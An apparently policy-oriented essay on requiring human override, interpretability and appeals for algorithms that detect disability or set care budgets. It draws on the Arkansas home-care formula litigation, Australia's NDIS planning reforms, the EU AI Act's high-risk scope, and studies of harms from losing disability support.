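# Human Override and Interpretability for Algorithms That Detect Disability or Decide Access to Services

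## Which systems the rule covers and what it asks for

Public agencies, health services and insurers use algorithms to help decide who has a disability and what help a disabled person gets. Some of these algorithms are machine-learning models that find patterns in large sets of records. Others are simpler and use a formula to turn points from a questionnaire into hours of care or a sum of money. A wrong result can leave someone without the help they need to wash, eat or go on living at home, and the person often cannot find out what went wrong. This is why there is interest in a rule that people must be able to understand how such a system reaches its result, and that a human must be able to correct it. *Principles for Fairer, More Responsive Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Machledt and Edwards, 2023), written for the National Health Law Program, a US advocacy organisation, calls for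 both, in the form of plain-language reasons and a manual override.

Such a rule has to cover two kinds of system. A *detection system* is an algorithm that estimates from data whether a person has a disability or condition, such as software that estimates the chance of autism from a video of a toddler at play. A *gating system* is an algorithm whose result wholly or largely determines whether a person gets a service and how much of it.

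Detection often feeds into gating, because many services are open only to people with a particular diagnosis. If an insurer pays for autism therapy only after a diagnosis, a child whom the video software misses never reaches the insurer's system, however well designed it is. The diagnosis can also affect decisions after a person has applied. Brown, Richardson and colleagues report in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* that some US benefit tools base a person's support on the needs typical of their diagnosis, regardless of their actual needs.

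### One applicant, from interview to letter

The applicant, Joan Pike, and the numbers in her case are fictional. The steps follow a real system that Idaho adopted in 2011 for home care under Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

A 61-year-old woman with multiple sclerosis lives alone and has had 24 hours of paid home care a week. On bad days she cannot get out of bed without help, but the agency reassesses her on a good day, when she can more or less dress herself.

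| Step | What happens | Where a human could step in |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Years earlier, a hospital's detection system flagged probable multiple sclerosis on her scan. Without a diagnosis she could not have applied. | A neurologist confirms or rejects the flag. |
| Interview | An assessor asks what she can do. She describes that morning. | The assessor asks about bad days, or reads her doctor's letter. |
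| Answers | The assessor rates her need for help from 0 to 4 in five activities and types in the ratings: washing 2, dressing 2, eating 1, using the toilet 1, getting from bed to chair 2. | A colleague, or Joan Pike herself, checks the ratings. |
| Score | The program adds them up: 8 out of 20. | A reviewer replaces the score. |
| Budget | The program looks up the band. A score of 5 to 8 buys 14 hours a week, and 9 to 12 buys 24. At $30 an hour her yearly budget falls from $37,440 to $21,840. | A manager sets a different number of hours. |
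| Letter | The agency posts a letter with the new amount. | An official holds the letter back. Once it has gone out, she can challenge it. |

One more point on any of the five activities would have kept her at 24 hours. An assessor can change the program's input by asking about bad days, or a manager can override its output by restoring the 24 hours. A rule can provide for either without the other. Idaho allowed managers to raise a budget only where a person's "health and safety" required it. Nobody had defined the phrase, and according to Brown and colleagues, the result was deep cuts and long, difficult appeals.

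### Four properties that come apart

A system is *interpretable* if a person can follow how it turns its inputs into its result. Joan Pike's points table is interpretable because anyone with the table and her five ratings can do the sum. But the system could still be no use to her if the agency published the table on its website, sent her a letter containing only a dollar figure, forbade staff to change that figure and refused to hear complaints.

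An *explanation* is an account of why a particular decision was made, given to staff or to the person affected. Suppose the agency replaces the table with a large neural network, which calculates its result from millions of numerical weights, and a second program tells her that her hours fell because she now needs less help with dressing. That is an explanation, but nobody can be sure it is true because nobody can follow the network's calculation. Even an accurate explanation may not help her much, since, as Machledt and Edwards note, a person who learns how a decision was made still cannot contest the tool's assumptions if those are secret.

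An *override* is the power of an authorised human to replace a system's result without having to rerun the system. A manager who can type 24 over the 14 has this power even if the model is opaque and the letter gives no reasons. An official who can only send Joan Pike back for another interview does not have it, because the same program will produce the next figure.

An *appeal* is a challenge by the affected person, after the decision, to someone who did not make it. An outside panel could hear her case even if the agency keeps its table secret, gives no reasons and allows its own staff no discretion, but she would have to argue without knowing how the decision was made. A law that promises only "transparency", or only "a human in the loop", can therefore leave out most of what she needs, so it is better to require each of the four by name.

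The letter conveys an *adverse decision*, one that refuses, cuts, delays or ends a service or payment. If Joan Pike does qualify for 24 hours, she is a *false negative*, a person who has the disability or qualifies for the service but whom the system misses or refuses. A *false positive* is someone whom the system wrongly marks as having a disability or wrongly finds to qualify. *Abstention* is a system's refusal to give a result when it is too uncertain, so that a human must examine the case properly and decide. It might be appropriate when a score is one point short of the next band. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's result even when other evidence shows it is wrong, as when a manager approves 14 hours despite the neurologist's letter about bad days in the file. The *override rate* is the share of a system's results that humans change. If managers change 30 budgets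 in 1,000, the rate is 3%.

### The duties behind the rule

Much of the legal case for such a rule rests on the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted by the General Assembly in 2006. Article 5 obliges states to prohibit disability discrimination and to take steps to ensure reasonable accommodation, meaning adjustments that a particular person needs and that do not impose an undue burden. Article 25 requires that disabled people get the same range and quality of health care as others, and forbids discrimination against them in health insurance. Article 19 recognises their equal right to live in the community, with access to the in-home support and personal assistance they need to do so. Article 28 recognises their right to an adequate standard of living and to social protection.

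None of these articles mentions algorithms or fixes a number of care hours, and the Convention lets states realise economic and social rights progressively, within their available resources. It does not by itself forbid a cut like Joan Pike's. A requirement for human override has to be inferred, and the strongest basis seems to be reasonable accommodation. If a person is entitled to an adjustment for her particular case, somebody must have the power to make it, and a formula without exceptions leaves nobody with that power. The argument for interpretability is less direct. It rests on the ban on discrimination, which is hard to enforce when outsiders cannot see how a system treats people with unusual conditions.

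### What counts as automated

A drafter has to decide early which systems the rule covers, and a dispute in Australia shows how much can depend on the word "automated". The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) supports about 750,000 people, and its agency, the NDIA, is preparing a new way of setting their budgets. *I-CAN v6 and new framework planning*, a guide by the training firm etrainu, says the start date has slipped from mid-2026 to 1 April 2027. Under the process described in the NDIA's *a new way of planning* (2025), a trained assessor holds a structured conversation with the person and writes a report, a method set out in the rules converts the report into a budget, and staff approve the plan. In 9News' *The NDIS is introducing computer-generated plans. Here's what that means* (2025), an agency spokesperson called the assessment "not automated" and said it does not use artificial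 intelligence.

Managers gave their own staff more detail. *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut* (Lyons, 2025) reports that a director told an internal briefing in November 2025 that the generated budget is "not a recommendation". The official who signs it off can accept the assessment or ask for a replacement, but cannot change the figure. Under the existing arrangements, software produces draft plans that staff can amend.

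An assessor and an approving official both remain in the process, so the objection in Weisenberger (2026), *Human v Algorithm. NDIS wrecking ball misses target*, that the reform strips humans out goes too far if taken literally. A better objection is that a decision is no less automated for involving a human who cannot change the result. The official vouches for the inputs, and the formula then sets the budget without human judgment. The power to reject an assessment is a real check on a careless interview, but it does not help a person whose interview was accurate and whose needs the formula fits badly.

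The two sides disagree partly because they are describing different steps. The agency's statement is about the assessment, which a person carries out, while the complaint is about the budget. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a chapter in the Cambridge University Press collection *Money, Power, and AI*, separates the same two steps in an earlier Australian plan, which the government shelved in July 2021. In its analysis, scoring people to decide who could enter the scheme was not true automated decision-making, but turning the scores into one of 400 template funding packages was.

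The label now matters in law. Parliament passed amendments to the NDIS legislation on 19 August 2026, according to the NDIA's *Securing the NDIS for future generations* (2026). The Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) summarises them as permitting automated administrative decision-making within the scheme. The government's fact sheet, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), refers to "some administrative tasks", such as processing claims and payments. The Human Technology Institute (2026), at the University of Technology Sydney, read the original bill more broadly, as allowing the agency's chief executive to automate many types of decision. A later amendment requires the chief executive to publish details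 of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, so this requirement may not cover a tool that doesn't carry the label. People who took part in the government's consultation seem to have cared little about the label. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS new framework planning what we heard summary report* (2026), they wanted clear rules on how AI "or computer systems" help set budgets, and on how people will check them.

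### A scope set by technology or by effect

Limiting the rule to AI keeps it narrow and aims it at the technology that is hardest to understand, but the boundary of AI is hard to draw. The EU's AI Act, the best-known law of this type, defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) places much software and automated decision-making outside that definition, and the Act's own recitals exclude systems that only execute rules written entirely by people. Joan Pike's points table appears to be such a system. Yet the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lists expert and knowledge-based systems among the kinds of AI that bodies can seek approval to assess. A system whose rules were written by people may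 therefore still count as AI, though an agency that wants to avoid the duties could argue that its own does not.

Alternatively, coverage can depend on how a system's result affects the person. Machledt and Edwards take this approach and cover any standardised logic that assesses eligibility for public benefits or access to them, including simple protocols that leave little room for human judgment. Past failures support this approach. They cite a home care screening tool that kept finding people with cerebral palsy ineligible because its coding instructions did not match the eligibility criteria, an error that did not require machine learning. In the Idaho case, a class action on behalf of more than 4,000 people, the judge found that the state had built its budget tool on a small, unrepresentative set of data and that copying figures from form to form made human error likely. An AI-only rule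 would probably not have covered the coding error, and lawyers could have argued over whether the Idaho tool was AI.

A scope set by effect can also cover harmless and even helpful automation. When US states expanded Medicaid, many used existing data to find adults who already received food assistance and sent them a shorter form, which raised enrolment by hundreds of thousands. Applying all the duties to such a program would slow it down and protect hardly anyone. The sensible way to narrow the scope is again by effect, keeping the heavy duties for systems that can produce an adverse decision. A workable clause might cover any system, whatever its technology, whose result refuses, cuts, delays or ends a disabled person's service or payment, sets its amount, or determines whether the person can apply at all, even if a human formally approves the result. The wording on applying would cover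 detection systems whose output controls access, and the wording on approval would deal with the Australian argument.

### The EU AI Act: scope and dates

The AI Act uses both tests in turn. A system must first be AI, and then its intended purpose decides whether it is "high-risk", the class that carries the duties on human oversight. There are two ways into that class. One is for products and their safety components that need an independent assessment under the EU product laws in Annex I, and this is where diagnostic software that counts as a medical device will often belong. The other is a closed list of uses in Annex III. Point 5 of that list includes deciding on essential public benefits and services, as well as risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, an online guide, gives examples:

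| Intended use of the AI system | Classification |
|---|---|
| Sharing out limited home-care hours among eligible people | High-risk |
| Flagging sickness-benefit claims for investigation | High-risk |
| Predicting a group's medical costs to set its health insurance premium | High-risk |
| Summarising medical reports for a case handler who must still review them | Exempt as a narrow or preparatory task |
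| Identifying people who need preventive care, with no influence on who gets it | Outside the list |
| Checking health insurance claims and working out the payment | Outside the list |

The entry on insurance claims is hard to defend from a disabled person's point of view. An insurer has high-risk duties if it uses AI to price a policy, but may have none if it uses AI to refuse payment for a wheelchair under the same policy, even though the refusal is a much more direct barrier. The entry on preventive care is better because the exclusion no longer applies once a detection system's results affect who gets the care.

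The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) takes nearly the opposite position on human involvement from the Australian agency. Under the draft, having a human in the process does not affect whether a use belongs on the list, and adding one is not enough to escape the high-risk class. At most, human involvement can help show that a system qualifies for an exemption because it does a minor job, such as a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Providers make that judgment themselves, but the exemption never covers profiling, which in EU data protection law includes automated evaluation of a person's health. A system that scored Joan Pike's needs would therefore be hard to exempt. The draft also treats linked modules as a single system when their joint output materially influences a decision, so separating a detection model from a budget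 model would not help a provider either. Arguing that a real person approves every plan would thus be a poor defence for a budget tool in Europe, though arguing that the tool is not AI might be a complete one. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply to the uses in Annex III on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and in July 2026 the EU postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III, which covers public benefits and insurance pricing, and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. If a high-risk system meant for public authorities is already in use before those dates, its provider and the authority have until 2 August 2030 to comply. An insurer's older pricing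 system comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly, and until then the vendor can keep selling copies of the same model.

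## What a wrong decision does to health, safety and participation

The EU's list sorts AI systems by purpose, but within a single entry, one error can cost a person a few weeks of bus fares and another can leave someone lying in the same position all night. Requiring the same safeguards against both would be odd, so a drafter needs a way to judge how much damage an error can do. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) describes financial, social and medical harms from algorithms in public benefits, ranging from ruined credit to lost independence and preventable death. The best-documented case is a home-care programme in Arkansas.

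### The Arkansas formula

Arkansas uses Medicaid money to pay aides who help disabled and older people at home with tasks such as washing, eating and getting out of bed. For about 17 years, a nurse visited each person, asked questions and set their weekly hours, often as many as 56. This changed in January 2016, according to *ARChoices*, a handout by Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers later sued the state. The nurse still asked more than 280 questions, but a set of algorithms called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs, now sorted the person into one of 23 groups. Each group had a fixed number of hours that the nurse could no longer change.

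Only about 60 of the answers affected the sorting, which worked like a flowchart, so a single answer could send a person down a different branch. On some items, a rating of 3 instead of 4 meant dozens fewer hours of care a month. The Guardian's *What happened when a ‘wildly irrational’ algorithm made crucial healthcare decisions* (2021) reports that one point, for instance for a fever in the previous three days, could greatly change a person's care for a whole year. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who designed the system, has said that there are always people at the margin. That is true of any system with bands, but an agency can choose how much care a person loses by moving from one band to the next.

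Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and cannot use her hands. She lived alone with 56 hours of help a week. In 2016 an assessor typed her answers into a laptop and told her she would now get 32 hours, though her condition had not improved. When she protested, the assessor replied, "Sorry, that's what the computer is showing me." Brown and colleagues report that Bradley Ledgerwood, a small-town alderman who also has cerebral palsy, had his hours cut from 56 to 32 as well. His mother was paid to provide this care.

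The department's review in May 2016 found that 47% of people on the programme, about 4,000, had lost hours. Officials said that many others had gained, but they produced no data on the size of the cuts or the increases. The figures for individual losses come from people who went to lawyers. Justia's case summary, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, reports that the plaintiffs alleged an average cut of 43% to their own hours. Most of the roughly 100 people who came to Legal Aid in a year had previously received at least 40 hours and had lost between 20% and 60%. Legal Aid concluded that the most severely disabled people had probably lost the most. This sample can't confirm that, because people with large cuts are more likely to call a lawyer, but the design of the groups gives the conclusion some support. In November 2016 only 158 people, about 2% of the programme,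 were in the group that received 46 hours, and two months earlier nobody had qualified for the top allowance of 81.

State officials defended the change by arguing that the nurses' decisions had been open to favouritism. The Arkansas Department of Human Services points out that the federal government approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. Fries defends the formula as a fair way to divide a limited budget. It was never meant to calculate how many hours a person needs, and he told the Guardian, "We're not saying that the size of the pie is correct."

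His defence means that "error" can refer to two things. The software may put someone in the wrong group, or it may put her in the right group but that group gets too few hours for her to live safely. Either way, she goes without the same help. An audit of the code would catch only the wrong grouping. The department chose the hours, and it admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it based them on.

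### The errors in the software

The first programming fault was discovered by accident during a federal trial in October 2016. Fries agreed to work out by hand which group one plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs, belonged in. His answer differed from the software's, and the state's lawyer admitted a mistake and promised to restore her hours. The company that ran the software had installed a version of the algorithm that ignored diabetes. Fries later reported to the state that the omission had hurt about 19% of beneficiaries. He did not accept that it was an error, since New York used the same version, and he called the choice between the two versions marginal.

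The second fault was that the company had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, and its president accepted the blame. According to The Markup (2020), the errors in handling the two conditions lowered the hours of hundreds of people and were discovered only through a lawsuit. The director of the responsible division and his senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it.

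Assessors made mistakes too. One recorded that a man with a double amputation had no mobility problem because he got around in a wheelchair. Even perfect software would not have caught that type of error, and assessors made such errors long before 2016. The coding faults affected more people. A nurse who misunderstands cerebral palsy harms the people she assesses, while a coding error about it affects every cerebral palsy case in the state on the same day, and the letters sent out all look normal.

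Few people managed to correct their own case. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the litigation, said that at one point 196 people had appealed and nine had won, mostly his own clients and mostly on procedural grounds. When officials learned of the cerebral palsy fault, some suggested in emails that people who had not appealed had given up their right to object, although those people had no way to know about the fault. One official eventually wrote that compensating them felt like the right thing to do.

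### Injuries and rulings

Dobbs had to train herself to use the toilet at set times and put off baths because there was no time for them. De Liban described clients who lay in their own waste, skipped meals or developed bed sores because nobody came to turn them. Bed sores can become infected and take months to heal. The legal database Midpage (2017) summarises similar harms in the state court case, including missed treatments, a higher risk of falls and worsening medical conditions.

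This evidence comes from the plaintiffs and their lawyers, and nobody seems to have counted how many of the 4,000 developed sores or went to hospital. It is still strong evidence that the injuries happened, because the state had the chance to contest it. The state argued in court that the harms were speculative, and the Arkansas Supreme Court disagreed. The evidence on deaths is weaker. A lawyer in Washington DC told the Guardian that some clients had died after a new algorithm cut their services in 2018. Many people who need home care are already very ill, so her account cannot establish that the cuts caused their deaths, though it would justify an investigation.

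The courts intervened slowly and on narrow grounds. In late 2016 the federal judge held that the state's letters did not explain the cuts well enough. The state improved the letters and resumed cutting hours. Seven people then sued in state court in January 2017, arguing that the department had adopted the formula without properly notifying the public. Within two weeks the court temporarily barred the department from reassessing them and reducing their hours. The state Supreme Court upheld the order on 9 November 2017, holding that the seven were likely to win and had shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot make good later. The order covered only those seven people, and everyone else stayed under the formula for another six months.

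On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the formula statewide until the department adopted it by a proper procedure. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that his reason was inadequate public notice. He did not decide whether the groups were sensible or the hours sufficient, so the department could try again. It obtained an emergency rule the same week, which the court also blocked, and about five months later it brought back an amended version through the ordinary procedure. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, the legislator who announced approval of the rules told disabled witnesses that it was "not the system we want". The Guardian's account, in which the courts finally threw the system out in 2018, slightly oversimplifies what happened.

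The state dropped the formula soon afterwards. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by De Liban's current organisation, TechTonic Justice, describes the replacement that Arkansas used from 2019. It was technically simpler, and it classified 30% of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care. Many of them lost their care before they could appeal.

During the dispute, a federal Medicaid official told Arkansas that it could not return to letting nurses set hours, because her agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports. This should worry anyone drafting an override, because a state can give staff the power to correct a formula and then find that its main funder forbids them to use it.

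### Measuring what the loss of support does

Testimony shows what can happen to a person who loses support. To find out how often it happens, researchers need to compare people who lost support with similar people who kept it. Two studies come close to making that comparison, but neither involves an algorithm like the one in Arkansas.

*'First, do no harm'* (Barr, Taylor-Robinson and colleagues, 2015) studied the Work Capability Assessment, a checklist of what a person can do that the UK government used to decide who could stay on its main out-of-work disability benefit. Between 2010 and 2013, the government reassessed 1.03 million existing claimants in England, about 80% of the total, at different rates in different places. The study examined whether mental health across 149 local authority areas worsened more where more people were reassessed. It compared each area with its own past and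 adjusted for unemployment, wages, council spending and existing trends.

| Outcome | Extra cases per 10,000 people reassessed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Suicides | 6 | 2 to 9 |
| Self-reported mental health problems | 2,700 | 548 to 4,840 |
| Antidepressant items prescribed | 7,020 | 3,930 to 10,100 |

Across England this comes to about 590 additional suicides, or 5% of the total (range 220 to 950). As a check, Barr and colleagues also tested for links that the policy should not have produced. They found no link between reassessments and suicide or mental health problems among people over 65, whom the policy did not cover, and no link with heart conditions. Reassessments in one period predicted worse mental health in the next, but worsening mental health did not predict more reassessments.

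The main weakness is that the data describe areas, so they cannot show whether the government had reassessed the people who died. *Personal independence payments among people who access mental health services* (2024) makes this objection and concludes that, without data on individuals, nobody can tell whether the link is causal or a coincidence. That seems slightly too severe given the checks on older people and heart disease, since a coincidence would have to affect the mental health of working-age people in exactly the areas with the most reassessments, without affecting their neighbours. One estimate does call for caution, however, because 2,700 new mental health problems per 10,000 reassessments would mean that more than a quarter of those reassessed became ill, unless the strain also affected their families. The confidence interval runs from about 5% to 48%, so the direction of the effect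 is much better established than its size.

People on disability pensions already have a raised risk of suicide, according to several cohort studies in *The relationship between work disability and subsequent suicide or self-harm* (2022), so a list of claimants who died after an assessment proves little on its own. Barr and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring changes within each area. However, they cannot separate the stress of being assessed from the loss of money, because their figures count everyone who was assessed, including those who kept their benefit. If the assessment itself causes some of the harm, a correct decision will not prevent that harm, and needlessly reassessing people whose conditions will not change is itself harmful.

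The second study better isolates the effect of losing money. *Does Welfare Prevent Crime?* (Deshpande and Mueller-Smith, 2022) looked at young people who received Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a US payment for disabled people on low incomes. A law enacted on 22 August 1996 required the government to review them at 18 under the stricter adult criteria. Nearly 90% of those who turned 18 just after that date were reviewed, compared with almost none of those who turned 18 just before it. Turning 18 a few weeks earlier or later should make no other difference to their lives, so any gap between the two groups is probably an effect of the law.

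The later group averaged 2.21 criminal charges over the next two decades, against 2.04 in the earlier group. The law removed only about 36% of the later group from SSI, so the effect on a person who lost the payment is the difference of 0.17 divided by 0.36. That is nearly half a charge, or an increase of just over 20%. By the same calculation, losing the payment raised the chance of spending time in prison in a given year from 4.7% to 7.6%. Charges for offences that bring in money, such as theft, fraud and prostitution, rose by 60%, while other charges rose by only 10%, which suggests that people were replacing lost income.

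The government saved little. For each person removed, it gained about $49,000 from extra tax and lower spending on benefits and Medicaid, but spent $41,000 on police, courts and prison. The researchers put the harm to victims at a further $85,600.

This is better evidence of cause than the British study, but for a narrower group. It follows people who turned 18 around one date in 1996, and the court records cover only about a third of the original sample. People with conditions such as ADHD were over-represented among those who lost SSI, and people with cerebral palsy were under-represented. The results are weak evidence about someone like Dobbs, who lost physical help rather than cash.

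Both studies measure the harm of withdrawing support, which does not obviously depend on whether a person or an algorithm made the decision. They cannot show whether an algorithm makes more mistakes than an official, or whether a refusal hurts more when it comes from a formula. Officials made the decisions in the British process, and it had serious faults, since nearly 40% of people who appealed got the decision overturned. The studies also do not separate wrong decisions from correct ones, and many of the young Americans presumably did not qualify under the adult test. The harm from a false negative is probably greater than the average, because someone who really qualifies is less able to manage without support.

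### Work, school and living at home

An agency that tracks only hospital admissions and deaths will miss much of the harm a wrong decision does. Larkin Seiler, who has cerebral palsy, works for an environmental engineering firm in Idaho. An aide gets him out of bed and dressed, returns to help with lunch and the toilet, and comes again in the evening. Idaho's formula cut his yearly budget from $52,000 in 2007 to $28,000 by 2012. He might have stayed healthy on the smaller sum and still lost his job, since he cannot get to work if nobody comes in the morning.

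In the SSI study, a rough test of whether losing cash payments pushes people into work, a few young people found steady work after removal, but most became poorer. Removal raised the share earning at least $15,000 a year, roughly a full-time minimum wage, from 10% to 14%. Average earnings rose by about $800 a year, while the lost benefit was worth nearly $10,000. Removal was about twice as likely to lead to a charge for a money-making crime as to steady employment. There is even less reason to expect cutting personal care to raise employment, because that care is often what makes a job possible.

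There is little evidence on how wrong decisions affect schooling. The Arkansas and Idaho disputes concern adults' care, and Deshpande and Mueller-Smith mention dropping out of school only as a possible reason the effects last, without measuring it. Even so, if a detection system misses a child's dyslexia or autism, the child may spend a year without the right teaching, and extra help at nine does not fully replace a year of learning to read at seven. Rules that cover children should therefore treat a missed school year as a loss that an agency can't make up later.

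When care hours are short, outings are often the first thing to go, because an aide with two hours will spend them on washing and food. Dobbs weighed trips to church against a clean home. Nebraska cut Nicholas Bessey's funding by 35% after assessing him with a tool from interRAI, the research group behind the Arkansas system, though his condition had not improved. The National Health Law Program's release *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* quotes his sister, who said that before he had this level of care he missed out on simple things such as going to the park. The organisation is helping to bring his lawsuit, and its release gives only his side. A budget formula is unlikely to record a trip to the park as a need, which is one reason such cuts can look harmless in an agency's data.

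The most serious loss of participation is a move into an institution, which Dobbs, Ledgerwood, Seiler and Bessey's sister all feared. Dobbs and Seiler stayed at home, but both had their support restored, so their cases can't show what happens to people whose support stays cut. Arkansas does not seem to have tracked how many people moved into nursing homes after a cut, although this would have been among the most useful numbers to collect and the state would have had a financial reason to collect it. The department estimated that the average yearly cost per person was $18,170 on the home-care programme and $50,100 in a nursing home or other institution. People in institutions may need more care, so the difference may overstate what one avoidable move costs, but a few such moves could still cancel the savings from many small cuts.

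### When the system wrongly finds a disability

The errors described so far are false negatives, or cuts that have the same effect. A false positive may bring a person services, but the harm it does depends on who receives the result. If a detection system wrongly flags multiple sclerosis on a scan and only a neurologist sees the flag, the patient has some anxiety and another appointment. If the flag goes into a file that an insurer, employer or school can read, she may pay more for cover, lose a promotion or be put in a separate class, and she may never learn why.

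Surveillance is a particular risk for parents. A wrong label of intellectual disability or mental illness could make a family look dangerous to social workers. Critics have raised this concern about the child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Once officials watch a family more closely, they find more to record, and the new records seem to confirm the label. Appeals procedures for benefits are little use here, because they begin with a refusal letter, and nobody notifies families when a score rises.

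A gating system can also wrongly find that someone qualifies, which often harms other people. The Arkansas programme had a cap of 8,176 places in 2017, so once it was full, a person who did not need a place could keep out someone who did. The person who got the place can also suffer if the agency later corrects the mistake and demands the money back.

These harms are real but do not cancel out the others, and an agency should be wary of treating one false positive as equal to one false negative. Paying for ten unnecessary hours wastes a few hundred dollars, while withholding ten necessary hours can put someone in hospital. When a label leads to surveillance, a false positive may be the worse error, so the agency has to compare the two errors based on what it does with the result.

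### Grading a decision

The evidence above suggests four questions to ask about an error before deciding how strict the safeguards should be. The scale below is a working proposal with no legal standing, and it scores each answer from 1 to 3.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How severe is the harm? | Inconvenience or a small expense | Lost income, work, schooling or contact with others | Injury, serious illness, death or a move into an institution |
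| How fast does it come? | After several months | Within weeks | Before anyone could realistically review the decision |
| Can the agency reverse it? | Yes, with back pay or a refund | In part | No |
| Can the person object? | She gets clear reasons and help, and keeps the service meanwhile | She can appeal, but lacks reasons, help or the service | She does not know of the decision or cannot challenge it |

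Severity sets the starting grade, and a 3 on any other question raises it by one, up to a maximum of 3. The grade is not the sum of the four scores, although that would be simpler, because a good appeals procedure could then offset a risk of death in the total. An error that affects many people at once needs a faster response from the agency, but the number of people does not change the grade, because the harm to each person is the same.

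How quickly a wrong decision causes harm has to be judged against how quickly it can be corrected. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before an agency stops welfare payments, partly because a person may have nothing to live on while waiting. Arkansas partly followed this principle by letting anyone who appealed within 10 days keep their old hours of care until the hearing. But those who lost owed the state for the extra care, which must have discouraged people with good cases. Even a successful appeal leaves the algorithm unchanged for the next person, as Tech Policy Press notes.

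In the first of two fictional cases, a man with quadriplegia has an aide who turns him twice a night, and a new score removes the night hours. The severity is 3 because he could develop a deep sore or choke with nobody there to help. The harm could happen on the first night, well before any hearing, and back pay would not undo it. His ability to object is perhaps a 2, since he may be able to telephone a lawyer in the morning, but the grade is 3 regardless. A cut like this should not take effect until a human with the power to cancel it has looked at his case, and he should keep his aide during any appeal without running up a debt.

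The other case is a woman with epilepsy who cannot drive and has to pay her own fares for three weeks because the software rejected her medical form and delayed her free bus pass. This scores 1 for severity and 2 for speed, the agency can refund her, and the letter includes a contact she can ring. The overall grade is 1, and a quick correction with a refund is enough. But suppose she has no money for fares and takes the bus to dialysis three times a week. Missing even a few sessions could kill her, so the same delay is now a 3. An agency cannot know this from the type of service, so it needs to ask on the application form what she uses the bus for, and to have someone who can issue a temporary pass the same day.

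## Testing the system on people whose needs are unusual

An agency that has graded the errors its system could make still has to measure how often the system makes them, and for whom. One accuracy figure for the whole caseload is not enough, because disabled people differ from the average applicant and from each other. A system can be accurate overall but inaccurate for the people who depend on it most.

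### How a good average hides bad results

Two people with cerebral palsy may have very different needs. One might need a taller desk and the other someone to turn her at night. Needs also change from day to day. Joan Pike, the fictional applicant, scored 8 on a good day. On a day when she could not get out of bed alone, the assessor might have rated her 3 for dressing and 4 for getting from bed to chair. She would then have scored 11 and kept her 24 hours. The program adds correctly on both days, so testing the software alone would not reveal the problem.

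A person with several needs can also require more help than those needs would require separately. Many deaf people rely on sight, to sign or lip-read, and many blind people rely on hearing. A deafblind person may be unable to rely on either. A formula that adds points for deafness to points for blindness will underestimate the help she needs, however carefully the assessor rates each item.

Each group of people with unusual needs is small, so a system's errors on that group barely affect its overall error rate. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agency tests its system on 10,000 past cases, 40 of them involving deafblind people. The system gets half of those 40 wrong and 2% of the rest. It therefore makes about 219 errors, an overall error rate of 2.2%. Correcting all 20 errors on deafblind people would lower that rate by only 0.2 percentage points, so a developer whose target is overall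 accuracy has little reason to investigate them.

### Statistical discrimination

Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, argues that collecting more data will not fully solve this. Statistical systems learn what most people have in common, and disabled people are often far from the average in several ways at once. She has described testing models for self-driving cars on a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards. The models would have run her over. When Treviranus later tested models trained on more data about wheelchair users, they made the same error with greater confidence, because most people in wheelchairs move forwards.

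Treviranus chaired the committee behind Accessibility Standards Canada's national standard *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2:2025). The standard defines *statistical discrimination* as the negative impact of statistical reasoning on people who are outliers or far from the average in the data. (Economists use the term to mean judging an individual by the average of her group.) The standard distinguishes this from biased data, because representing each group proportionally does not fix it. If deafblind people are 0.4% of applicants, a proportional set of 10,000 records contains only 40 of them.

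The argument is convincing for rare combinations of needs, but it does not show that extra data is useless. An agency can collect 400 records from deafblind people, which should help if their needs have enough in common. More data will help much less with someone whose combination of conditions appears nowhere else in the records. Human assessors also reason from typical cases, as did the Arkansas assessor who thought a double amputee in a wheelchair had no mobility problem. Their advantage is that they can notice something odd and ask another question, if they have the time and training.

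### The demands of the Canadian standard

CAN-ASC-6.2 requires organisations to make their systems comparably accurate, reliable and robust for disabled people, and to report the results for disabled people separately. Organisations must pay disabled people fairly to test a system's accessibility before anyone uses it, and must have neutral experts check it before they buy it. Where the harm could be serious or irreversible, an organisation may not use a lack of statistics as a reason to postpone protection. This matters for very small groups, because good statistics on them may never exist.

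A separate result for "people with disabilities" is still an average, and it could hide the results for deafblind applicants as the overall figure did. The standard does not list the groups to test, define "comparably" or set a pass mark. Its introduction explains that technical precision could not cover the diversity of disabled people or keep pace with AI, and says more precise guidance will follow. That is reasonable for a framework, but an agency that wants to write the standard into a contract will have to supply its own figures.

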